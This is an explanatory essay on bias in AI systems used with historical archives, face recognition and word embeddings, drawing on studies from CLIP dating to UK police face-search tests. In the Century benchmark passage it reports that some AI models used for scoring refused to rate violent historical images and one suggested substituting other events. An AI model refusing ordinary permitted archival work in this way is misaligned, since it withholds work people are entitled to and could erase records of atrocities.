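A model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, can learn from the captions instead of using a fixed list. *(Mis)Matching Metadata* notes that if the original captions are kept, CLIP "simply repeats the contemporary description". Trained on albums like La Contemporaine's, it might learn to call African soldiers "French wounded", and it could learn much worse descriptions from an album made by a colonial administrator.

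Search filters can also hide records. On the Imperial War Museum's website, a search for First World War photographs returned more than 135,000 results, and adding the word "colonial" cut these to 507. One of the 507 was a poster for a day honouring France's African and colonial troops. Because someone had filed it as a photograph, it did not appear in a search for posters. One misfiled poster is little evidence of how often this happens, but there are so few such records that each omission matters more.

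EyCon's most promising remedy is to match pictures without using their captions. A program turns each picture into an embedding and finds pictures with similar embeddings, so it can match the two copies of the 1917 photograph however the archives describe them. The project then keeps both captions. Matching works less well for pictures from old newspapers because the printing was coarse.

### What models expect from a photograph

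EyCon also wanted to warn users about distressing pictures, so it tried Google Vision, a commercial labelling service. Of 200 photographs containing corpses, the service rated only 5 as "likely" to be violent and another 22 as "possibly" violent. It occasionally labelled pictures of corpses "racy". The test doesn't establish why, but the image collections that developers commonly use consist mostly of recent colour photographs from Europe and America, which look very different from a picture of a body on a 1915 battlefield.

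The evidence about the effect of colour is better. In *Blind Dates*, Barancová, Wevers and van Noord (2023) used 39,866 black-and-white press photographs from the Dutch agency De Boer, dating from 1950 to 1999. They set aside a fifth for testing and used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to match each one to a phrase such as "a photograph from the year 1950", with one phrase for every year.

The model was wrong by 15.8 years on average. Answering "1975" every time would give an average error of about 12.5 years for photographs spread evenly over those fifty years. The model's dates also tended to be too early. Barancová and colleagues suspected that this was because the photographs were grey, so they coloured them with another program and repeated the test. The average error fell to 13.2 years, and the errors now leaned slightly towards later dates. The model had dated a grey photograph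 of a church to 1952, but it dated the coloured version correctly to 1999.

They then trained a simple classifier on OpenCLIP's embeddings of the other four-fifths of the photographs. The average error dropped to 6.65 years, the bias towards the past disappeared, and colouring the pictures no longer helped. (In an earlier study with different photographs, people were wrong by 10.9 years on average.) So the embeddings already contained useful information about dates, and the problem was how the model connected pictures with the words for years.

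This repair needs thousands of reliably dated photographs, which a press agency has but an archive with boxes of undated colonial photographs does not. The classifier also may not transfer well to those photographs. It did better on pictures with people in them, perhaps because of clothes and hairstyles, and Dutch fashions don't help much in dating a photograph from Senegal.

Ortiz Pablo, Badri and colleagues (2023), in *Bias mitigation techniques in image classification*, tried to make a gender classifier fairer on photographs from Sweden's National Museums of World Culture. They had 3,128 pictures from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, from which a program extracted 4,897 faces, 52.4% of them female. They tested three methods on two neural networks:

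- Reweighting makes errors on the rarer gender count for more during training.
- Image augmentation randomly flips, rotates and shifts the training pictures and changes their contrast.
- Threshold change moves the score at which the program switches from "female" to "male".

They also tried transfer learning, training a network on the 108,501 modern faces in FairFace before training it on the museum's photographs.

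When trained only on the museum's photographs, Xception, the larger network, labelled every face female, or, with reweighting, every face male. The smaller network, EfficientNet, reached 78.5% accuracy on its own and 84.5% with transfer learning, but transfer learning did little to make it fairer. With all the methods combined, its accuracy was 82.1% and it labelled equal numbers of faces male and female. Ortiz Pablo and colleagues consider this the fairest version, and conclude that none of the three methods makes the model fairer by itself.

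The combination got a perfect score on one measure, but the researchers had set the threshold to make the two totals it compares equal, so the score mostly shows that the setting worked. The share of faces that the model labelled correctly still differed between men and women by about three percentage points. The results also suggest that most of the improvement came from changing the threshold. On its own, this change cut the gap between the two totals from about 4% of the faces to under 1%, although the starting gap varied so much between runs that this may be partly chance.

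A more serious limitation is that the photographs were labelled only by gender, with only two categories. The people in them came from many cultures, so nobody could check whether the classifier failed more often on women from one region, or whether the face-extraction program missed some groups more often than others.

### Descriptions of sensitive images

Newer models can write a paragraph about a photograph, so they can make more elaborate mistakes. For *Century*, a Google DeepMind project, Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 historical images about conflict, oppression, discrimination and reform. They searched 37.8 million records of Wikipedia images, using search terms generated from a database of linked facts and from two language models. They added 128 images by hand from Wikipedia's lists of important photographs.

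They then asked four models to describe the images and give the historical context, without supplying captions. Four models, including three of those being tested, scored the descriptions, and people scored a sample covering 63 of the images. By the human ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the main subject correctly in 45.5% of its descriptions and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 12.2%. The automatic ratings were higher (53.3% and 21.9%) but put the two in the same order. Much stronger models have since replaced all four tested models, so the kinds of error are now more informative than the rates.

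One photograph shows Paul and Tatiana Rusesabagina, married activists from Rwanda, beside an American ambassador. A model described the three as African Americans who were probably leaders in their community. A model also described the chains in a famous portrait of the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel as having shackled enslaved Africans, when they were a ship's launching chains. In both cases the model seems to have based its description on one visible feature and the story most often told about it.

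Other errors were omissions. For a map of three Iranian provinces, including one called Kurdistan, models described the Azerbaijani minority in detail and left out the Kurds. Some of the models used for scoring refused to rate violent images, and one suggested using other events from Iraq's history instead. An archive that followed such advice would lose records of atrocities.

The wording of the request also affected the descriptions. When asked for historical context, a model recognised the well-known photograph of a hooded prisoner at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. It suggested the Grim Reaper or a Ringwraith from *The Lord of the Rings* when asked only to describe the image. According to the automatic ratings, asking for context raised GPT-4o's rate of correct identification from 38.2% to 54.6%, but lowered the share of its descriptions that avoided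 stating opinions as facts from 97.9% to 82.3%. For Claude 3 Opus, that share fell from 83.2% to 46.7%.

GPT-4o identified the subject in 56% of cases for North America, 30% for Northern Europe, 67% for Eastern Africa and 100% for Western Africa, so the results don't show that these models do best on Western history. Some regions had very few images, so these figures are rough. The images also came from English-language Wikipedia pages, so somebody had already thought the events worth an article in English. Photographs in an uncaptioned album from a colonial garrison would probably be much harder to identify.

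Akbulut and colleagues based their scoring on guidelines from museums, archives and Wikipedia, which favour neutral language. They concede that a persecuted community might want a caption to condemn what the picture shows. Their human raters also hardly agreed on what counts as loaded language (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, compared with 0.74 for identifying the subject). Treating neutrality as a measurable property of a caption therefore seems premature.

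### Using a model to look for bias

Models that can describe old pictures might also find prejudice in them and in their captions. In *Bias Detection in Cultural Heritage Metadata*, Oddi, Romagna and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 50 images and captions from the Italian culture ministry's catalogue. They picked these with keywords such as "woman", "slave" and "servant", so the sample should contain more stereotypes than the catalogue as a whole.

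When Oddi and colleagues asked GPT-4o an open question about bias, it reported gender bias in all 50 images and 37 of the captions. Flagging every image does not help a curator decide which ones to review. The researchers then gave the model a checklist of specific cues and compared its answers with those of human annotators.

| Cue on the checklist | Images marked by people | Images marked by GPT-4o |
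|---|---|---|
| Woman naked or mostly undressed | 25 | 24 |
| Woman looking away | 25 | 7 |
| Woman with her head bowed | 18 | 6 |
| Woman caressing herself | 10 | 0 |
| Women standing still while men act | 4 | 9 |
| Man shown taller than the woman | 2 | 5 |

The model did well on nudity, though similar totals don't prove that it marked the same images. It missed most of the cues in posture and gaze, and it over-reported contrasts between men and women. For example, it marked the women as passive compared with men in a picture of a woman and two girls decorating a cake, although the picture showed no men.

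The results on ethnicity are harder to interpret. With the open question, GPT-4o reported ethnic bias in nine captions, including some that described Black people as servants or slaves, but with the checklist it found none. It did not mark "persone di colore" in one caption, even though the checklist listed that expression as objectionable. Oddi and colleagues say that a human reader would easily notice the phrase, but according to their own tally the human annotators found no ethnic bias in any caption either. The examples are too few and the human judgments too uncertain to show how well GPT-4o detects ethnic bias, but the study does show that the model's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

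### Deleting, replacing or annotating old terms

Curators face a dilemma when they find an offensive term in a catalogue. The term is evidence of how an institution or government saw the people in its records, but it can also hurt those people's descendants when they look up their own history, and a model trained on the catalogue will learn it as a correct description.

Deleting offensive terms stops the harm most directly, but it destroys evidence, including evidence against the institution itself. Historians of colonial racism would then find an archive that seems less racist than it was. Deletion can also make a record impossible to find if the offensive term was the only word that identified the group.

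Replacing an old term keeps the record findable under a word that people use now. For its 2019 exhibition *Le Modèle noir*, the Musée d'Orsay in Paris retitled some works, dropping the word "négresse" from one and adding the names of Black sitters to others. Naming the sitters restores an identity that the old titles had removed. But if the museum does not also keep the old title, readers can no longer tell that it was changed. Replacement also requires somebody to know the right word. Changing "Senegalese" to "Malian" on a guess would create a new error, which readers may trust because it looks like a recent correction.

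Annotation keeps the old term and adds an explanation. *(Mis)Matching Metadata* favours this approach because it treats a photograph's metadata as part of its history. DE-BIAS, a project linked to Europeana, the European Union's online platform for digitised collections, also favours it. The drawbacks are that readers still see the slur and somebody has to write all the explanations.

*Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis et al., 2025) describes how the DE-BIAS project tried to make annotation affordable. The project compiled 687 contentious terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian, with explanations and suggested alternatives. It drew on more than 170 sources and held 12 sessions with over 60 people from the affected communities and their allies. Many participants preferred explaining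 a term to replacing or masking it, because an explanation acknowledges past discrimination and the people who resisted it.

The five lists are not translations of one another. "Queer" is on the English list because it was once an insult, but not on the Italian one, because Italians adopted the word recently and only in its positive sense.

The tool reduces each word in a record to its dictionary form, looks for exact matches with the list, and discards matches that are part of a name, such as the Italian surname Sordo ("deaf"). About a quarter of the terms are harmless in some contexts, such as "race" when it means a running race. For these, a language model uses the surrounding text and the project's explanation to determine whether to flag the word. Because the less predictable language model handles only these ambiguous terms, most of the work is plain word-matching that curators can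 check.

By 2025 the tool had processed more than 7.9 million records, and Europeana now shows its users explanations of the terms it detects. The number of records processed does not measure the tool's accuracy. For *D4.2 Evaluation of the DE-BIAS tool*, Rose (2024) collected 22 survey responses from heritage professionals. Ten of the eleven people in the main group who tried the standalone version found it easy to use. They also found faults, such as the tool flagging "zwart" and "wit" (black and white) in Dutch records when the words described clothing, which the developers then fixed. Rose did not ask respondents whether the explanations made the records less hurtful to the people described in them.

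Annotation also helps models less than it helps readers. If a developer trains a model on the titles alone, the model will learn the old term without the explanation. An archive could avoid this by putting a current description in the title and moving the old wording to a separate field, marked with its date and source. Historians could still search the old wording, and developers could leave it out. This combines replacement with annotation and seems better than either alone. However, it takes more work and depends on developers treating the two fields differently.

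A tool that checks records against a list of offensive words can't detect when a record leaves people out. Participants in the DE-BIAS sessions complained that catalogues often contain harmful language and fail to reflect their communities' knowledge and points of view. "French wounded evacuated to the rear" contains no offensive word, so such a tool would not flag it.

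## Groups and regions with too few examples

A model trained on records that leave a group out tends to make more mistakes about that group, even if nothing in the records is offensive. A face recognition model, for example, is trained to produce similar embeddings for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar embeddings for photographs of different people. It learns whatever distinguishes the people in its training data. If nearly all of them are European, the model learns little about what distinguishes one Nigerian woman from another, so their embeddings are similar and the system mistakes one woman for the other.

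Chance also matters more in small samples. The uncertainty of an average estimated from n examples is proportional to 1/√n, so a group with a hundredth of the examples has ten times the uncertainty. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but they also do worse with fewer examples.

### How an average hides a group

Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each group's share of the cases, and e₁, e₂ and so on its error rate. The overall error rate is

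E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … = Σ w_g · e_g

Suppose that 95% of cases come from a group with a 2% error rate and 5% from a group with a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%. A developer who sees only the overall rate has no reason to suspect that the model is wrong in 30% of the second group's cases.

The formula also shows why developers may leave such a failure alone. Halving the second group's error rate would lower E by 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the first group's rate from 2% to 1.2% would have about the same effect, and may well be easier because that group has plenty of examples.

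### Colour film and dark skin

A shortage of usable examples can begin with how photographs are made. From the 1950s, Kodak supplied photo laboratories with reference cards showing a white woman, and technicians adjusted the colours of their prints until her skin looked right. The cards became known as Shirley cards, after an early model. The media scholar Lorna Roth traced their history in 2009 and found that Kodak's colour film had also been designed with light skin in mind. In a class photograph exposed for the white children, Black children's faces could lose almost all detail except the eyes and teeth.

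According to Roth, Kodak's engineers improved the rendering of browns partly because makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about their advertisements. Cards showing women of several ethnic groups came into use only in the 1990s.

A model cannot recover detail that a film negative never captured. This matters for archives that want to label twentieth-century photographs, although it is hard to say how much error it causes. It explains much less about today's face recognition, which developers train mostly on digital pictures, though poor exposure still causes errors. In *FRTE Demographics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from around the world, distinguishes two kinds of error. A missed match, in which the software fails to connect two pictures of the same person, often results from poor photography, such as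 under-exposure of dark skin. A false match, in which it connects pictures of two different people, occurs even with excellent photographs. NIST names too few training examples from a group as one possible cause of higher false match rates.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the portraits by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use.

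| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on the test collection. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of these portraits but only 4.4% of IJB-A, a collection researchers often used at the time. If IBM's program had the same four error rates on IJB-A, its overall error would be about 5% instead of 12.1%.

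Within months, all three companies had released new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them in 2019, and Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data, but it had also changed the classifier, so the improvement doesn't show how much the data contributed.

Skin colour may not have been the problem. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, altered the skin tone in pictures while leaving the rest of the face unchanged, and found that skin type did not drive the accuracy gap. Hair length did not drive it either, but lipstick and eye make-up strongly predicted a "female" label. Most of the researchers worked at IBM, which had an interest in the answer, but the method is sound in principle. The result is compatible with a shortage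 of examples, because a collection with few dark-skinned women lacks their range of features and styles as well as their skin tones.

Training on equal numbers of examples from each group doesn't guarantee equal error rates. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which the Pew Research Center trained several models on equal numbers of pictures of women and men. Every model was at least slightly more accurate for one gender than for the other.

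### Face recognition in official tests

The *Gender Shades* figures are error rates for labelling a face's gender, which is a different task from recognising whose face it is, so they are not error rates for police searches. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) compared the two tasks and found that pictures with a wrong gender label were more likely to be involved in missed matches but less likely to be involved in false matches.

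In a study published in 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from American government databases. Many algorithms produced far more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. This is some of the best evidence that training data is at least partly to blame, since Chinese developers presumably had more East Asian faces to train on. However, the companies also differ in other ways that could affect the results.

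The gaps have persisted despite large gains in accuracy. In *Facial recognition technology* (2026), CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. According to that analysis, the best-performing system in March 2025 produced false matches 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. That ratio compares two extremes and is so large partly because the men's rate is tiny. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups remained in NIST's September 2026 results.

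Britain has published unusually detailed tests of the facial recognition software its police use. Officers can compare a face from a security camera or phone with the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each stored face a similarity score and lists those above a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used existing pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false match.

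| Threshold | Right person found, when present | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

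At a threshold of 0.80, the average rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black women was 9.9%. Only 60 Black women took part, so the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 15%, but even 5% is over a hundred times the rate for White people. The test did not examine Cognitec's training data, so it does not explain the gap.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, but they reversed the order a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained about losing leads, as the share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches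 by about 7 percentage points, but the drop would probably be larger with blurred pictures from real cases.

The police were also using old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says the upgrades significantly reduced bias.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. It made no errors over a wide range of thresholds when NPL tested it with the same volunteers for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At a much stricter threshold, it found the right person for 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. This is a great improvement, but the photographs were mostly sharp, and a test of 60 people can miss a rare fault. If a fault affected one Black woman in 50, a test of 60 Black women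 would miss it about 30% of the time.

Live face recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, is less widespread. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, Parliament's science office. The National Physical Laboratory tested one such product, Corsight's Apollo 4, at three thresholds. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher thresholds and gives no result for the lowest. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), an article by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports that Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

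### From a false match to an arrest

The person at risk in a database search is not the stranger in the security footage but somebody in the database who looks similar. That risk grows with the database. If each comparison has a probability p of producing a false match, a search of N faces produces at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In a search of 19 million faces, if p, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one false match is about 2%. If p is ten times higher for some group, that chance is about 17%. This calculation treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, and NIST cautions that some search algorithms don't work that way. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the British test, so at the same threshold false matches should be more common than in the table.

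Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, White men made up the largest share of top-ranked false matches (29%) because the police arrest so many of them. But they made up about 69% of the arrests in that calculation, while Black women made up about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false matches.

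A false face match harms someone only when people act on it, which is an easy mistake to make because the person matched resembles the suspect. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. Police then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him. She was comparing the same faces as the software, so her choice did not independently confirm the match. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match or on a line-up that directly follows one.

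Police in Florida made a similar mistake by treating lists of possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest, according to McConvey (2026) in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

British police inspectors published a review of retrospective facial recognition searches in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, they found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence that needed checking, not evidence. Some officers had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match,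 according to CaraComp's report on the review.

It is unclear how many innocent people this has affected. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but that nobody had counted the people officers questioned after a false match. The inspectors also criticised poor record-keeping, and without records many mistakes would never be discovered. Live cameras can cause harm more directly. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police in London held him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved who he was.

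### Countries and incomes

In a 2017 study, Shreya Shankar and colleagues at Google found that 45% of the pictures in ImageNet came from the United States, as did about a third of those in Open Images, Google's own collection.

In 2019, Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial object-recognition services on photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a project that documents how people live at different incomes. The error rate was about 10 percentage points higher for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

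When DeVries and colleagues tested image-recognition services on photographs of household soap, the services recognised a pump bottle from a British home, but several labelled a bar of soap from a Nepalese home as food. The researchers blamed both the origin of the training pictures and the practice of collecting them with English search words. A search for "wedding" mostly returns white dresses, while the Hindi word brings up quite different pictures.

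Image collections have changed slowly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 48% of the pictures in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, come from North America, 34% from Europe and 3% from Africa, and that 89% come from high-income economies.

Larger models alone have not closed the gap. Megan Richards and colleagues at Meta tested nearly a hundred models in 2023 and found that accuracy differed by 7 to 20 points between world regions. The gap was more than three times as wide for the best models as for the weakest, because accuracy had risen faster in regions where it was already high. In early experiments, retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures reduced the gap by more than two-thirds.

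In 2024 Angéline Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the data's role more directly. They compared vision-language models trained on pictures from the whole web with models trained only on pictures with English captions, a common way to filter training data. The English-only models did better on ImageNet but worse on pictures from poorer households and on landmarks outside the West. This is strong evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the data. A developer who judges a filter by its ImageNet score could therefore think it had improved a model when it had made the model worse for much of the world.

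### Historical knowledge by region

Language models are also more accurate about some parts of the world than others. Jakob Hauser and colleagues tested this in 2024 with HiST-LLM, a set of questions based on the Seshat database. In Seshat, historians and archaeologists record what is known about some 600 past societies. A typical question is whether a given society had a certain weapon or institution in a certain period. The model must choose among "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent", so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

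GPT-4 Turbo, the best of seven models, scored 46%. The more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, though the regional differences were fairly modest. Some errors looked like guesses based on better-known cases. For example, GPT-4 said that scale armour was present in one period of ancient Egypt, about 1,500 years before it appeared there.

The test is hard, since even a historian might hesitate between "present" and "inferred present". All seven models are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A low score for a region also does not prove that developers neglected it when they gathered text. Historians have written less about some societies, and some societies left no written records of their own, so part of the shortage comes from the scholarship.

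In 2024, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues asked 20 models for national statistics such as population. The models' error was about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Later that year, Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined MMLU, a general-knowledge test whose scores developers often quoted. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A model could therefore score highly while knowing very little about Africa.

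### Whether more data cures the problem

Collecting more examples is an obvious remedy with few drawbacks when the pictures are of soap. It has more drawbacks when they are of people, because somebody has to obtain the pictures and because, as Crawford and Paglen object, better recognition also helps surveillance.

In 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors were collecting face scans for Google, which wanted its Pixel 4 phone to unlock reliably for people with darker skin. Workers said that managers had told them to seek out homeless people in Atlanta, and that some people did not realise they were being recorded. The contractors paid people with $5 gift cards. Google suspended the collection. Its aim was reasonable, since it needed those faces to make the phone work equally well across skin tones, but the burden of providing them fell on the people least able to refuse.

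Adding Black women's faces to the training data may lower their false match rate, but adding their faces to a police database exposes them to false matches that could not otherwise have happened to them. The British inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people in these databases should not face this risk at all. A more accurate algorithm can also encourage the police to run more searches. If it halves the rate of false matches and the police then run four times as many searches, the number of false matches doubles.

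Sony's researchers tried to collect faces more fairly. Their Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues describe, contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Almost 45% of the pictures come from Africa. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph. Their median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. They agreed to this specific use of their pictures and can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to replace withdrawn pictures as far as it can.

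FHIBE is meant for testing models, not training them. Across eight tasks, such as finding faces or outlining bodies, models most often did best on people who were young, light-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, dark-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied. One face detector did worst on light-skinned men of African ancestry, and another on darker-skinned men of European ancestry.

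Using the detailed labels, Xiang and colleagues sometimes found a cause that more data from the affected group might not fix. Three face-matching models were less accurate for women, which they traced to women's more varied hairstyles. They suggest making the models robust to hairstyle, since collecting more women's faces could add to the "hypervisibility" of groups that are already closely watched. Another test compared FHIBE with an older collection. Programs found light-skinned people more easily in one and dark-skinned people more easily in the other. The difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body.

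Researchers also asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, neutral questions such as what a person's job was. Some answers were harmless, but others, such as "drug dealer" and "prostitute", followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry.

Collecting pictures with people's consent is expensive. Sony paid about $10.75 for each picture it collected, plus some $450,000 in fixed costs, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers worked on the project at various times. At that price per picture, a collection the size of LAION-400M would cost over $4 billion. Developers can afford to collect test data this way, but not yet the data needed to train the largest models.

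FHIBE is small even for testing. It divides people into 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and half of these have nine pictures or fewer. With nine pictures, a single mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points.

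## Prejudice learned from texts of earlier periods

Old newspapers may mention a marginalised group thousands of times and misdescribe it nearly every time, so adding more articles from the same papers doesn't help.

Researchers study this skew mainly by examining embeddings learned from one period's text. More recently, they have also trained language models on old text alone and examined the text these models produce.

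### How word use becomes an association

If "engineer" often appears near "he", "his" and men's names, its embedding ends up closer to the embedding of "he" than to that of "she". Cosine similarity measures this closeness on a scale from −1 to 1, and CLIP uses the same measure to compare pictures with labels.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, based the Word Embedding Association Test on this measure. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words such as "rose" and "pleasant". The embedding version needs two sets of target words, X and Y (for example, technical jobs and caring jobs), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (for example, words for men and words for women). Each target word w gets a score:

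s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose that each set contains a single word, with these made-up cosines:

| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 |
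| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The score for "engineer" is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the score for "nurse" is 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25. The difference between them is 0.40 and their standard deviation is 0.20, so d = 2, the highest possible value. But with one word per set, d is always 2 or −2 unless the two scores are equal, however small the difference between them. The test is informative only with longer lists, and most real lists have eight or more words per set. To check whether a result could be due to chance, a program reshuffles the words between the sets and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large.

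An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), gives detailed results for embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among White Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were (1.41), and men's names were more closely associated than women's with careers rather than family (1.81).

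Effect sizes like these show that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but not how prejudiced the text is. They also aren't comparable with results from the test on people, because the "subjects" here are words. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) adds that the word lists are usually small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. Without neutral words, it is hard to tell whether a text disparages one group or flatters the other.

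### A century of American English

The web text in that test mixed many years together. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) studied how associations changed over time in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They used nine sets of embeddings, each learned from books and other American texts of a single decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. They averaged the embeddings of words for women into one point and those of words for men into another, then measured how much closer each job word lay to one point than to the other. (This is the preprint, and some figures may differ in the 2018 journal version.)

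In every decade, the score tracked the share of women in each job according to the census. The relationship was also roughly the same across decades, with a score of −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12% women. Text from 1910 therefore contains a rough record of who did which job in 1910.

The text also contains opinions. This table shows the three adjectives most strongly associated with women (compared with men) and with Asian surnames (compared with White ones).

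| | 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | charming, placid, delicate | delicate, sweet, charming | maternal, morbid, artificial |
| Asian surnames | irresponsible, envious, barbaric | disorganized, outrageous, pompous | inhibited, passive, dissolute |

Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word, because embeddings are noisy. The broader shifts are more reliable. Words for intelligence became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while the association between women and words for physical appearance did not change significantly. Words typically used to describe outsiders became steadily less associated with Asian surnames over the century.

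The study by Garg and colleagues has no results for Black Americans, the group that American writers of 1910 probably insulted most. This is because the researchers identified ethnic groups by surname, and their method produced almost the same list of surnames for Black and White Americans.

In 2023 Nadav Borenstein and colleagues studied newspapers printed in the colonial Caribbean in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. These newspapers carried advertisements for people who had escaped slavery, so they often describe enslaved people in their enslavers' words. The researchers found that associations with race and with gender depended on each other, so one could not predict the associations for Black women by adding those for Black people to those for women. Scanning software had misread many words in the old print, and the researchers also had to trade the stability of their embeddings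 against how well the embeddings fitted the text.

### When an association is accurate

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also compared the gender associations of 50 job words with the share of women in each job, using official American statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. In the published paper, Caliskan and colleagues call associations of this kind "simply veridical", meaning true.

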